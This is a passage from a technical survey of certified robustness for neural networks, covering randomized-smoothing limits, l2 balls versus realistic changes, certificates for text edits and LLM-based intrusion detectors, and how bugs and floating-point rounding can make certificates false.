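For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, this limit is 2.3 grey levels on a 224 × 224 image. Gaussian noise gives 0.76 of a level. Another distribution might give up to three times as much, but none can reach 4 levels (4/255) with this σ and these votes. For uniform noise, the limit is 0.003 of a level.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the noise is independent between pixels. If a certificate has to hold for every base classifier, the noise must make x and x + v hard to tell apart for every permitted perturbation v, because otherwise some base classifier could distinguish them and change its votes. An l∞ ball of radius ε contains vectors of length ε√d, including at least d/2 at right angles to one another.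 The noise must mask a shift of that length in all those directions, so its variance must grow in proportion to d in 99% of the pixels. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying under l2 and dividing the radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do for l∞. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches the same rate for l∞ and adds that l1 radii cannot grow with the dimension.

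These results concern rates of growth, and their constants can be loose. For example, with a budget of 8/255 on ImageNet and a lead of 0.5 in the vote shares, the bound of Blum and colleagues requires σ to be at least about 0.6, while Gaussian smoothing would need a σ of about 18.

The limits also assume that the certifier uses no information about the base classifier except its vote shares. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses how smoothing might get around them. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* mentions an algorithm that collects more information and certifies larger radii, but is 100 times slower.

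Higher resolution reduces the l∞ radius less than the formula suggests, because σ can increase with resolution. If an image shows the same scene with four times as many pixels, √d doubles, but the classifier can tolerate about twice the σ, so the l∞ radius stays about the same.

### Everyday changes in l2 terms

The table gives the l2 length of some ordinary changes, calculated for simplified pictures.

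| Change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value one level brighter | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Every value brighter by 10% of the range | 5.5 | 39 |
| Shift by one pixel | 4.9 | 13 |
| Rotation by one degree | 0.8 | 12 |
| Sticker on 1% of the picture | 2.8 | 19 |
| Light fog | 1.7 | 12 |
| Usual certified radii | 0.14 to 1 | 0.14 to 3 |

For the shift and the rotation, the picture has two flat areas that differ by half the brightness range and meet at a vertical edge down the middle. On CIFAR-10, the shift changes one pixel in each of the 32 rows by 0.5 in all three colour channels. That changes 96 values, so the l2 distance is 0.5 × √96, or 4.9. A real photograph has many edges, so the distance is usually greater. The sticker changes every value it covers by half the range. The fog moves each value a tenth of the way towards a light grey that differs from the picture by a root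 mean square of 0.3.

Most of these changes are outside even the largest commonly used balls. The network may still handle all of them correctly, but only testing or a different proof can establish that. Cullen and colleagues add that the l2 length of a geometric change may not reflect how hard the change is to make or notice.

### Attacks outside the ball

Networks trained for l2 certificates resist some changes that their certificates do not cover. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack with l∞ limits on the larger BRONet, trained without generated images. Its accuracy at a limit of 2/255 was 68.8%, three points higher than that of SABR, a network trained for this limit. But SABR is proven robust on 62.6% of the images at 2/255, while BRONet's l2 certificates cover only 42.5% at a slightly smaller limit.

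Under attack at 8/255, BRONet's accuracy fell to 21.0%, compared with 35.7% for SABR and 73.7% for the best adversarially trained network. The l2 length of such a perturbation can be four times the largest radius at which Lai and colleagues certified BRONet. Robustness therefore extends to perturbations slightly outside the ball, but much less to those far outside it.

### Where the l2 ball fits well

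The l2 ball suits small errors spread over the whole input, such as rounding. Storing an image in whole grey levels changes each value by at most half a level, so the total change has an l2 length of at most 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on ImageNet. A certificate at radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10 or radius 1 on ImageNet therefore proves that rounding cannot change the prediction.

Sensor noise with a standard deviation of s levels has a typical l2 norm of s√d/255. On ImageNet, radius 1 therefore covers noise with s up to about 0.66, and radius 3 covers s up to about 2. Stronger noise is usually harmless too, because a random direction rarely points straight at the decision boundary, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

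The l2 length of two combined changes is at most the sum of their lengths. If rounding changes an image by at most 0.76, a certified radius of 1 therefore still covers any additional attack of length up to 0.24. A guarantee can also be carried back through earlier processing steps. Shrinking an image by averaging 2 × 2 blocks has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so a certified radius of 1 on the small image gives a radius of 2 on the original. These guarantees hold however the attacker searches for the perturbation, and anyone can check whether two images are within the radius by computing one distance.

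### Shifts, rotations and brightness

Cullen and colleagues recommend designing certificates for the expected attack instead of converting them from l2. For whole-pixel shifts, an evaluator can check every case. There are 25 ways to shift an image by at most two pixels along each axis, including no shift. If a Lipschitz network gives all 25 images the same class with a certified radius of at least r, no such shift followed by an l2 change smaller than r can alter the prediction.

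Overlapping l2 balls can cover a continuous range of rotations. In the CIFAR-10 picture with one edge, each degree of rotation moves the image by an l2 distance of about 0.79. A certificate at radius 36/255 therefore covers about 0.18 degrees on either side of an angle, and about 60 evenly spaced angles would cover every rotation of up to ten degrees in either direction. A picture with more edges needs more angles. The proof also requires an upper bound on how fast the image changes between those angles.

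Smoothing can add noise to the parameters of a transformation instead of to individual pixels. Suppose a program adds the same random number b, with σ = 0.1, to every pixel value. For a fixed image, the classifier's answer depends only on b, so the smoothing theorem applies with a one-dimensional input. A 99% majority gives a certified radius of 0.23, which covers any uniform brightness change of up to 59 levels on the 0–255 scale. The largest such change has an l2 length of 90 on ImageNet. The certificate covers only uniform brightness changes, and it requires two successive changes to add up exactly, which they don't if values are cut off at 0 or 1. Rotations have a similar problem, because turning a picture by three degrees and then by two blurs it slightly more than turning it by five, and a proof has to allow for the difference.

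### Stickers

A sticker can completely change the pixels it covers but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, describes derandomized smoothing, which certifies against such stickers by averaging over separate pieces of the image instead of over Gaussian noise.

Suppose a program cuts a 224 × 224 picture into 49 squares of 32 × 32 pixels, classifies each square separately and takes a majority vote. A 32 × 32 sticker can touch at most four squares, wherever it is. In each of these squares, it can change a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner leads by more than eight votes, no sticker of this size can change the result. The proof is deterministic and allows any pattern on the sticker, but each vote relies on only 2% of the picture, which makes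 high accuracy difficult.

### Edits to text

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that the usual Lipschitz constant does not directly apply to text, because a text is a sequence of symbols, not a list of real numbers. Its length can also change. The Levenshtein distance, an alternative for text, counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

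Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, extend the Lipschitz method to this distance. Their classifier represents each character by a vector, its embedding, applies a convolution, sums the results over all positions and computes the class scores. One edit changes the sequence of embeddings by at most the largest norm of any embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. The convolution multiplies this change by at most the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, and the last layer multiplies it by at most the norm of the difference between two classes' weights. One edit can therefore change the margin between the two classes by at most the product of these three numbers, G. The certified number of edits is the margin over the closest rival class divided by G, rounded down.

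Training divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, so that G is at most 1. On AG-News, a collection of news items, one version of the classifier had a clean accuracy of 74.8% and a certified accuracy of 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. Trying every possible single edit, up to 85,686 per text, gave a true robust accuracy of 62.1%, so the bound understates robust accuracy for one edit by 23 percentage points. But computing a certificate takes about a hundredth of a second, while trying all the edits takes 29 seconds.

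Certified accuracy was higher on long texts, where one character matters less. For two edits, it was at most 1.8% on SST-2, which consists of short excerpts from film reviews, but reached 75.3% on 50 long articles from a fake-news dataset, only four points below accuracy under attack. The Lipschitz constraint also lowers accuracy considerably. On SST-2, the same design reached 86% to 89% without the constraint and 63% to 67% with it, while always giving the same answer scores 55.7%.

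Smoothing also works for text edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) randomly deletes parts of the text and takes a vote over the shortened versions. If each unit of text is deleted independently with probability q, all of r replaced units are deleted with probability q^r. The remaining text is then the same as it would be for the original, so r replacements can change any class's vote share by at most 1 − q^r. The prediction is safe if the winning class leads by more than twice that amount. With q = 0.9 and a lead of 0.9, this covers five replacements. Replacements are the worst case, so the same radius holds for insertions and deletions.

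Edit distance also doesn't reliably measure changes in meaning. Changing "now" to "not" takes one character edit and can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while replacing "good" with "excellent" takes nine and barely changes it.

### Limiting the ball to what an attacker controls

In some applications, an attacker can change only part of the input. Li studies systems that detect attacks on computer networks from measurements of the traffic, such as packet sizes and port numbers. A remote attacker chooses the packets it sends but not the server's replies. Li counts 14, 25 and 27 features that an attacker can set directly in three datasets, and adds smoothing noise only to those features. The certificate covers an l2 ball of changes to these features, with all the others held fixed.

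With so few features, the l2 radius needed to cover an l∞ ball is only a few times the l∞ radius. For 14 features scaled from 0 to 1, an l2 radius of 0.19 covers a change of up to 0.05 in every feature, because √14 is about 3.7. On two of the datasets, 55% to 100% of the test inputs were correctly classified and certified at this radius. Median certified radii ranged from 0.45 to 0.96. Li used only 200 votes per input, which limits the radius to about 0.46 for σ = 0.25, and could probably have certified larger radii with more votes.

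The classifiers were two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which read the measurements as text. Training with noise raised certified accuracy on these datasets from between 14% and 57% to between 68% and 100%. The choice of which features received noise mattered less. Adding noise to all features instead of only the controllable ones lowered certified accuracy by up to 72 points, but most of that gap arose because the model had not trained with noise on all features. When the training noise matched, the gap on one dataset was 4 to 19 points, and noise on randomly chosen features did about as well on average as noise on the controllable ones.

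The certificate still doesn't cover some changes an attacker can make. Li lists TCP flags (single bits in a packet's header) among the features an attacker can set. Flipping one is a change of length 1, which is larger than any of the median radii. Li excludes features an attacker can influence only through sustained behaviour, such as the rate of traffic, so slowing down an attack may take it outside the ball.

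### Language models

Most proofs for text apply to small models or narrow sets of changes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested networks with a single convolutional layer. They name three obstacles to extending their method to transformers: standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, transformers perform poorly on single-character input, and tokenizers, which group characters into larger units, have no known Lipschitz constant for edits. Verifiers can handle some transformers if the attacker can only replace words with listed synonyms.

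Smoothing places no condition on the model, so it also works for a large language model that chooses from a fixed set of labels, as Li's detectors do. The certificates for those detectors cover changes to the numbers before the program writes them out as text, not arbitrary changes to the prompt. Random deletion could in principle certify a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless against a few edits, but that certificate would not cover an attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt.

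A small l2 ball around a prompt's embeddings may contain no other text, because different tokens have separate embeddings. A certificate for that ball would then cover no change to the prompt's wording. The certificates described here also all assume a fixed set of classes, so a proof about open-ended answers would first need a definition of when two answers count as the same.

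## Can a certificate be false?

A certificate can be false even if the theorem behind it is correct. The theorem that converts a network's margin and Lipschitz constant L into a certified radius assumes exact arithmetic. Applying it requires an algorithm that bounds L, a program that implements the algorithm, and a computer that rounds almost every result. The network also runs in rounded arithmetic. Researchers have found false certificates from each of these sources of error.

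### An algorithm that errs on the wrong side

The usual bound on L is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, and programs can only approximate a spectral norm. Because the radius is the margin divided by √2 L, underestimating L makes the radius larger than the theorem allows, while overestimating L only makes it smaller than necessary.

Power iteration, which GloRo and LiResNet use, underestimates the spectral norm of a matrix M, which is the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. It starts from a vector v, repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, and then uses ‖Mv‖₂/‖v‖₂ as the estimate. This ratio is the factor by which M stretches v, so it can never exceed the spectral norm.

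The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has spectral norm 3. It triples the vector (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Power iteration from (1, 0) first estimates the norm as √5, or 2.236. One step replaces the vector with (5, 4), which raises the estimate to 2.984, and a second step gives 2.9998. From (1, −1), however, the estimate would stay at 1. A random starting vector almost never has exactly such a direction, but it can be close enough to slow the method down. Small errors also multiply across layers. If a program used 2.984 instead of 3 for each of ten layers, the product would be 5% too low and the radii almost 6% too large.

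Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues published in 2023, approaches the norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this step on the result. After the last step, the program computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It then takes one square root for each step to undo the squaring. In the example, the first step gives a matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its Frobenius norm is √82, or 9.055, and the square root of that is 3.009.

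| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 0) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.0001 |
| Exact norm | 3 | 3 |

The Frobenius norm combines the stretch factors along the main directions of the matrix, which are 3 and 1 in the example. After one step they are 9 and 1, and after two they are 81 and 1, so the smaller one soon makes almost no difference. Without any steps, the bound from the Frobenius norm was 4 to 16 times too high for each hidden layer of the networks that Murray tested, which made the product over all layers at least 10,000 times too high. For a matrix with 512 rows, 12 steps reduce the possible excess to less than 0.1%.

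For networks trained normally, the choice between Gram iteration and power iteration has little effect on how many test images are certified. With Gram iteration, Tobler and colleagues certified 0.02 percentage points fewer MNIST test images than GloRo's own code did with power iteration. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 0.30 points.

### Bugs in the reference code

Tobler and colleagues also found two programming errors in the code that Leino and colleagues released with GloRo, and reported them to the developers. The first error is in power iteration, which rescales its vector to length 1 after each step. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds a small constant, 10⁻⁹, to the length before dividing. If a layer's weights are tiny, this constant is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks and the estimated norm shrinks with it. In a toy network whose first layer had a norm of 0.00001,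 the code returned a value 6% too low.

More extreme weights produce much larger errors. The researchers rescaled two layers of an MNIST network that had 98.45% accuracy and no robust training, choosing the scales so that the changes cancelled out. This barely affected the product of the layer norms, but left one layer with tiny weights. GloRo's code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within this radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, so the network can be robust on at most 13.2% of the 10,000 test images.

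Someone could exploit this error by publishing a network and inviting users to check its robustness with the standard code. An expert would find the result suspicious, because Leino and colleagues certified only 63% at the same radius with a network trained for the purpose, but a user who knew only the reported figure would have no reason to doubt it.

The second error concerns ties. GloRo gives the abstention class ⊥ the runner-up's score plus an allowance for the attack, and abstains if ⊥ scores highest. When the code looks for the runner-up, it excludes every class tied for the top score instead of just the top class. If all the classes tie, no runner-up is left, and the code certifies the input at any radius, even though the input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST,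 Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Tests on ordinary networks and images are unlikely to reveal either error, because such small weights and exact ties are rare.

### Rounding in the certifier

Rounding can make a certificate false even when the code has no programming error. Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant decimal digits, so the computer rounds the result of nearly every operation. GloRo's code uses the same arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues built a toy network whose weights were close to the smallest numbers the format can represent normally. The code rounded the network's Lipschitz constants to zero and certified every input at every radius.

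In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched ordinary test images for adversarial examples that exploit rounding. They looked almost exactly at the edge of the certified ball, where an error in the last digits of the radius can make a certificate false. They ran β-CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, on a very small MNIST network at l2 distances where they had already found adversarial examples. It wrongly reported robustness for 53 of 2,078 images. A complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming did so for 1,531 of 9,671 images on a network with 100 hidden neurons.

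These failure rates probably overstate the problem. The researchers measured the length of each perturbation with ordinary rounded arithmetic, so some perturbations may have been slightly longer than the radius. When they repeated the experiment for linear classifiers with a guaranteed upper limit on the length, the highest success rate on MNIST fell from 23% to 0.16%. They did not repeat it for neural networks. The errors can also be extremely small, and in one MNIST example the radius was wrong only from the 13th decimal place.

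Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not always work, because the rounding error depends on the size of the numbers and on how many operations the program performs. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers for which an attack still succeeded after they reduced the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The program then reports the lower limit of the radius. When they applied this method to random linear classifiers, none of their attacks succeeded.

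Rounding also affects randomized smoothing. Jin and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 21% against smoothed MNIST classifiers, although the nominal failure probability was 0.1%. They again measured perturbation lengths leniently.

Interval arithmetic can account for rounding errors in the calculation of a smoothing radius, but not for errors in the noise. The smoothing theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise, but a computer draws the noise from a finite set of numbers and rounds the sum of image and noise. The noisy copies of two nearby images may therefore differ systematically in their last digits. A base classifier that reacted to those digits could return very different votes for the two images, which the theorem rules out for exact noise. An ordinary network is unlikely to behave like this, but the theorem's guarantee for every possible base classifier does not automatically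 extend to a program that implements smoothing.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny to rule out errors in its code and arithmetic. Dafny is a programming language whose built-in verifier checks whether code meets a written specification. Their specification requires that if the program certifies a list of scores at radius ε, every input that produces those scores is robust at ε. The program calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. It also rounds square roots upwards, so no step can make a Lipschitz constant too small.

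The certifier first computes an upper bound on each layer's norm by Gram iteration, then combines these bounds into a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. This takes a long time, but the certifier does it only once per network. To certify an input, it checks that the top class's score exceeds each other class's score by more than ε times the constant for that pair, which takes about 8 milliseconds.

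The program uses exact fractions, but the entries of the matrices in Gram iteration would become enormous if left alone, so it rescales each matrix and cuts its entries off after 16 decimal places. It calculates how large the resulting error can be and adds that to the bound. The proof also covers this step.

The one-time stage took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, whose input is about four times as large. Certified accuracy was 0.01 percentage points lower than with GloRo's unverified code on MNIST and 0.22 points lower on CIFAR-10.

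The proof assumes a few standard theorems, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts behind Gram iteration: each step squares the spectral norm, and the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. A more serious limitation is that the specification assumes exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds its results. The certifier also accepts only dense ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add in each layer.

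### Rounding in the network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding in the network can make a complete verifier's answers false. A complete verifier's bounds are exact, so they leave no slack for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, which certifies against l∞ changes. They dimmed MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until the verifier only just reported the network as robust, then searched for a permitted change that, together with rounding, would alter the prediction.

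Researchers ran each network with five programs for computing convolutions that are mathematically equivalent but round differently. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of these, more than any other method. Whether a certificate is true can therefore depend on the program or processor that runs the network.

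CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed versions. Its loose bounds offered some protection. But when Jia and Rinard were free to choose the network's design and weights, they produced false certificates from CROWN too. They also reject verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 as a safeguard, because an attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors larger.

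Lipschitz certificates are also usually loose, so Murray tested whether this looseness is enough to offset rounding errors in the network. The tests used the verified certifier and the three image networks of Tobler and colleagues. Each network ran in 32-bit arithmetic, and every counterexample was confirmed in exact arithmetic.

All three networks had false certificates, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, or between 0.0004 and 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. These certificates belonged to specially constructed inputs close to the decision boundary. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray searched for ordinary 8-bit images that would refute a test image's certificate and found none. The search can miss counterexamples, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny compared with the slack in most certificates.

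An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. A 32-bit number near one million can only be a multiple of 1/16. Adding 0.34 to 1,000,000 therefore gives 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting 1,000,000 again leaves 0.3125. Murray added large constants to the networks that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave errors of this kind in the scores. The constants do not affect the layer norms, and the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The exact-arithmetic certificates therefore stayed almost the same, but some were now false:

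| Altered network | Standard radius | Certified test images refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower limits, because the search may have missed some counterexamples. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals. The danger at standard radii appears small for a network from a trusted source, but a certificate for a network from an unknown source needs an explicit allowance for rounding error.

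### A check that allows for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding error. Rounding can change the scores by some minimum amount however close two inputs are, so a network in floating-point arithmetic has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray uses the constant of the network in exact arithmetic and bounds the rounding errors separately.

Let m be the exact margin of the predicted class over a rival, m̂ the margin that the network actually computes, and K the Lipschitz constant of m. Suppose rounding changes the margin by at most E₀ at the input x and by at most E₁ anywhere in the ball. For any x′ within ε of x,

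m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁ ≥ m(x) − Kε − E₁ ≥ m̂(x) − E₀ − Kε − E₁.

The first and last steps convert between the computed and the exact margin, and the middle step uses the Lipschitz constant. The prediction is therefore safe if, for every rival class,

m̂(x) > Kε + E₀ + E₁.

The usual check leaves out the rounding terms E₀ and E₁. For example, certifying a 1-Lipschitz network at ε = 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20. If the margin is 0.34, the certificate still holds as long as E₀ and E₁ add up to less than 0.14.

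The program finds these terms by following the possible error through the network. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, and then adds new rounding errors. The new errors grow with the size of the numbers and with how many products the layer adds up. The program also checks that no input in the ball can produce a number too large for the format.

These rounding-error bounds assume the worst case at every layer. Developers who certify a test set before deployment can tighten the bounds by running the network again in 64-bit arithmetic. The program measures the difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit results at the input and adds a bound on the much smaller 64-bit error. It also replaces the worst-case estimate of the size of the numbers in each layer with their measured size, plus an allowance for other inputs in the ball.

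The next table shows the effect on certified accuracy. Its last two columns are for DeepPoly, the linear-bound method that Murray used for comparison.

| Network | Exact arithmetic | With rounding, worst case | With rounding, measured | DeepPoly, exact | DeepPoly, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
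| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The CIFAR-10 network is the only one that loses more than four points, and measurement recovers more than half of that loss. CIFAR-10 images contain more numbers and have larger l2 norms, which increases the rounding errors, while the radius is smaller. On average, the allowance for rounding was 1.09 times the term Kε on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times on EMNIST-ByClass. Network size is not the cause, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point.

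The corrected check rejected every false certificate Murray found. On the altered networks, it certified nothing at the standard radii. It also certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, where the worst-case bounds become too large to be useful. In 64-bit arithmetic, allowing for rounding removed no certificates from any of the unaltered networks. Running such a network in 64-bit arithmetic would therefore preserve the full 35.95% on CIFAR-10, if the extra computation is acceptable.

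The DeepPoly results come from ERAN, which Murray describes as the only other public verifier that accounts for rounding in networks of this size. In its standard 32-bit mode, ERAN certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks. Murray therefore modified it to do its own calculations in 64-bit arithmetic and to count only part of the network's rounding, which favours ERAN. The modified ERAN still lost most of its certificates on three networks. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding to every multiplication in its analysis, and these allowances accumulate through the layers.

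As in exact arithmetic, the comparison is not entirely even, because ERAN has the easier task of checking a smaller region, but the networks were trained in a way that suits Murray's method. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the modified ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Murray's certifier also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a bound on the rounding errors, which cut the one-time calculation for CIFAR-10 from 19 hours to 20 seconds.

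### What still has to be trusted

No certifier yet has a proof that covers every level. Tobler and colleagues verified the program but not the network's arithmetic. Murray's theory covers that arithmetic, but no one has verified the program that applies it.

| What the certificate depends on | Tobler and colleagues | Murray |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical argument | Machine-checked, from standard theorems taken as given | Machine-checked, from standard theorems taken as given |
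| Certifier's code | Machine-checked | Tests and manual review |
| Certifier's arithmetic | Exact fractions | Exact fractions, and 64-bit arithmetic with proven error bounds |
| Rounding in the network | Not covered | Covered under standard rounding rules |
| Software and hardware that run the network | Not covered | Tests of rounding behaviour |
| Proof checker, compiler and processor that runs the certifier | Trusted | Trusted |

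Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but wrote the certifier separately in about 2,000 lines of Python. Its calculations for exact networks give the same results as the verified certifier on the three image networks. Murray used AI tools to develop both the proofs and the Python code. This matters more for the code, which has not been formally verified. Rocq checks every step of the proofs, so a person only has to confirm that the definitions, assumptions and theorems are the intended ones.

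The software that runs the network may also break the rounding rules the theory assumes. TensorFlow, a widely used library, replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero. Murray avoided TensorFlow in the experiments and extended the theory to this behaviour on paper, but not in Rocq. The theory does not cover specialised processors that combine several operations or mix 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. A user also has to check that the deployed weights are the ones the certifier examined.

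Neither of these certifiers can check LipNeXt or BRONet, the networks with the highest certified accuracy, because both handle only dense networks. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, which makes its Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole training process. LipNeXt's certificates rely on every weight matrix having a norm of exactly 1. If 64 matrices in a row each had a norm of 1.001, the product of the norms would be 1.066 and the certified radii could be 6.6% too large. Computing upper bounds on the norms of the final weights, for example by Gram iteration, would remove this doubt, but rounding when the network runs would still need a separate allowance.

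## What does certified accuracy on a test set say about inputs in operation?

A certificate covers only the ball around one input, even if it accounts for every rounding error, and almost all inputs in operation lie outside the balls around the test inputs. The 10,000 balls of radius 0.3 around the MNIST test images fill less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the space of possible 28 × 28 images. Most of that space is meaningless noise, but a newly written digit will almost always fall outside the balls too. Developers can use certified accuracy on the test set as a statistical estimate of certified accuracy on future inputs, or they can run the certifier on each input as it arrives.

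### Estimating the certified rate for future inputs

The MNIST network that Murray tested has certificates at ε = 0.3 for 9,574 of 10,000 test images, assuming exact arithmetic. If the test images are independent random draws from the source of all future inputs, this count has a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson bound that smoothing applies to votes can also be applied to images. If the true certified rate is 95.39%, the probability of a count of 9,574 or more is 5%, and it is smaller if the rate is lower. With 95% confidence, the certifier will succeed on at least 95.39% of future inputs. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is 95.08%.

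Smoothing takes so much computation that researchers often certify only 100 to 500 images, and the bound is then much further below the measured rate:

| Images certified | Certified rate | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9,574 of 10,000 | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| 479 of 500 | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| 96 of 100 | 96.0% | 91.1% |

The uncertainty is greater for rates closer to one half, such as the 64% that Hedayatnia and colleagues measured on 100 ImageNet images.

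Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler but looser bound. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses it to extend guarantees about random perturbations from single examples to a population. The bound is the certified share minus √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m)), where m is the number of examples and ψ is the permitted probability of error. For ψ = 0.05, the subtracted term is 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 13.6 points with 100.

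Either bound applies to one finished network, chosen without looking at the test results. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies greatly between networks that differ only in the random seed for training. A developer who trains ten networks and keeps the one with the best test result has probably picked one whose result is partly luck. The developer can correct for this by requiring 99.5% confidence for each of the ten, which lowers the MNIST bound to 95.2%, or by testing the chosen network on new images.

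The assumption that future inputs come from the same source as the test images is harder to defend, because cameras age, seasons change and users find new purposes for a system. If the probability of every set of inputs differs by at most t between testing and operation, the certified rate can fall by at most t. Developers rarely know t, but a value of 0.1 would lower the MNIST bound from 95.4% to 85.4%.

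Certified accuracy limits the damage from small changes to inputs that someone else selected, but the estimate is irrelevant when the attacker chooses the starting input. For example, an attacker can write many versions of a malicious file, run the certifier on each and submit one that has no certificate. A certified rate of 95.7% does not prevent this, because the attacker needs only one input from the other 4.3%.

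### Certifying each input as it arrives

A system can certify each input it receives at a fixed radius ε and pass the input to a person or a more cautious program when certification fails. The proof holds wherever the inputs come from. Their source affects only how often the system abstains and how often its certified answers are wrong.

Murray's Lipschitz certifier takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop, while smoothing took Cohen and colleagues 15 to 110 seconds per image, though with much larger networks. They used 100,000 votes per image to measure the largest possible radius. A run-time check only has to establish whether the radius reaches ε, which takes far fewer votes when the majority is clear. At σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.14, the true vote share has to exceed 61%. Once a separate sample has picked the class, 77 votes out of 100 are enough to establish this with the usual failure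 probability of 0.1%. Repeated attempts still weaken the guarantee, and an attacker can make them at run time by resubmitting the same image.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested their quick check as a first stage, with full smoothing only for the inputs it rejects. On ImageNet, this certified 72% of images with an average of 829 runs per image, while smoothing alone certified 70% with 2,000 runs per image. The combined guarantee is still an average over inputs, so it may fail more often for a particular class or group. The guarantee for Park and colleagues' surrogate is also an average, and they note that the surrogate may need monitoring or recalibration if the inputs change.

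Abstaining removes some wrong answers but also withholds correct ones. Murray's Fashion MNIST network, with the worst-case allowance for rounding, would treat its 10,000 test images as follows at ε = 0.25:

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, so the system answers | 7,847 | 369 |
| Not certified, so the system hands over | 1,063 | 721 |

Without the check, the network would give 1,090 wrong answers. The check reduces this to 369 but leaves 1,784 images for someone else to handle, most of which the network had classified correctly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on who takes over. A radiologist can look at another scan, but a car at speed may have no safe way to abstain. The CIFAR-10 network would hand over 81% of its images under the same rule, which makes it useless for most purposes.

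The run-time check can also reveal drift, because counting certificates requires no labels. If the true certified rate is at least 95.4%, fewer than 920 certificates in 1,000 independent inputs would be extremely unlikely, so such a count would be good evidence that the inputs have changed. An unchanged rate is weaker evidence that they have not, since the network's predictions may be just as robust to perturbation on new inputs that it gets wrong.

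### What the received input proves about the original

A certificate at the received input shows how the network would have classified the untampered original only if the attacker cannot move an input further than the certified radius, as in the theorem of Mangal and colleagues. The limit on how far the attacker can move an input has to come from knowledge of the application, such as which measurements an outsider can influence.

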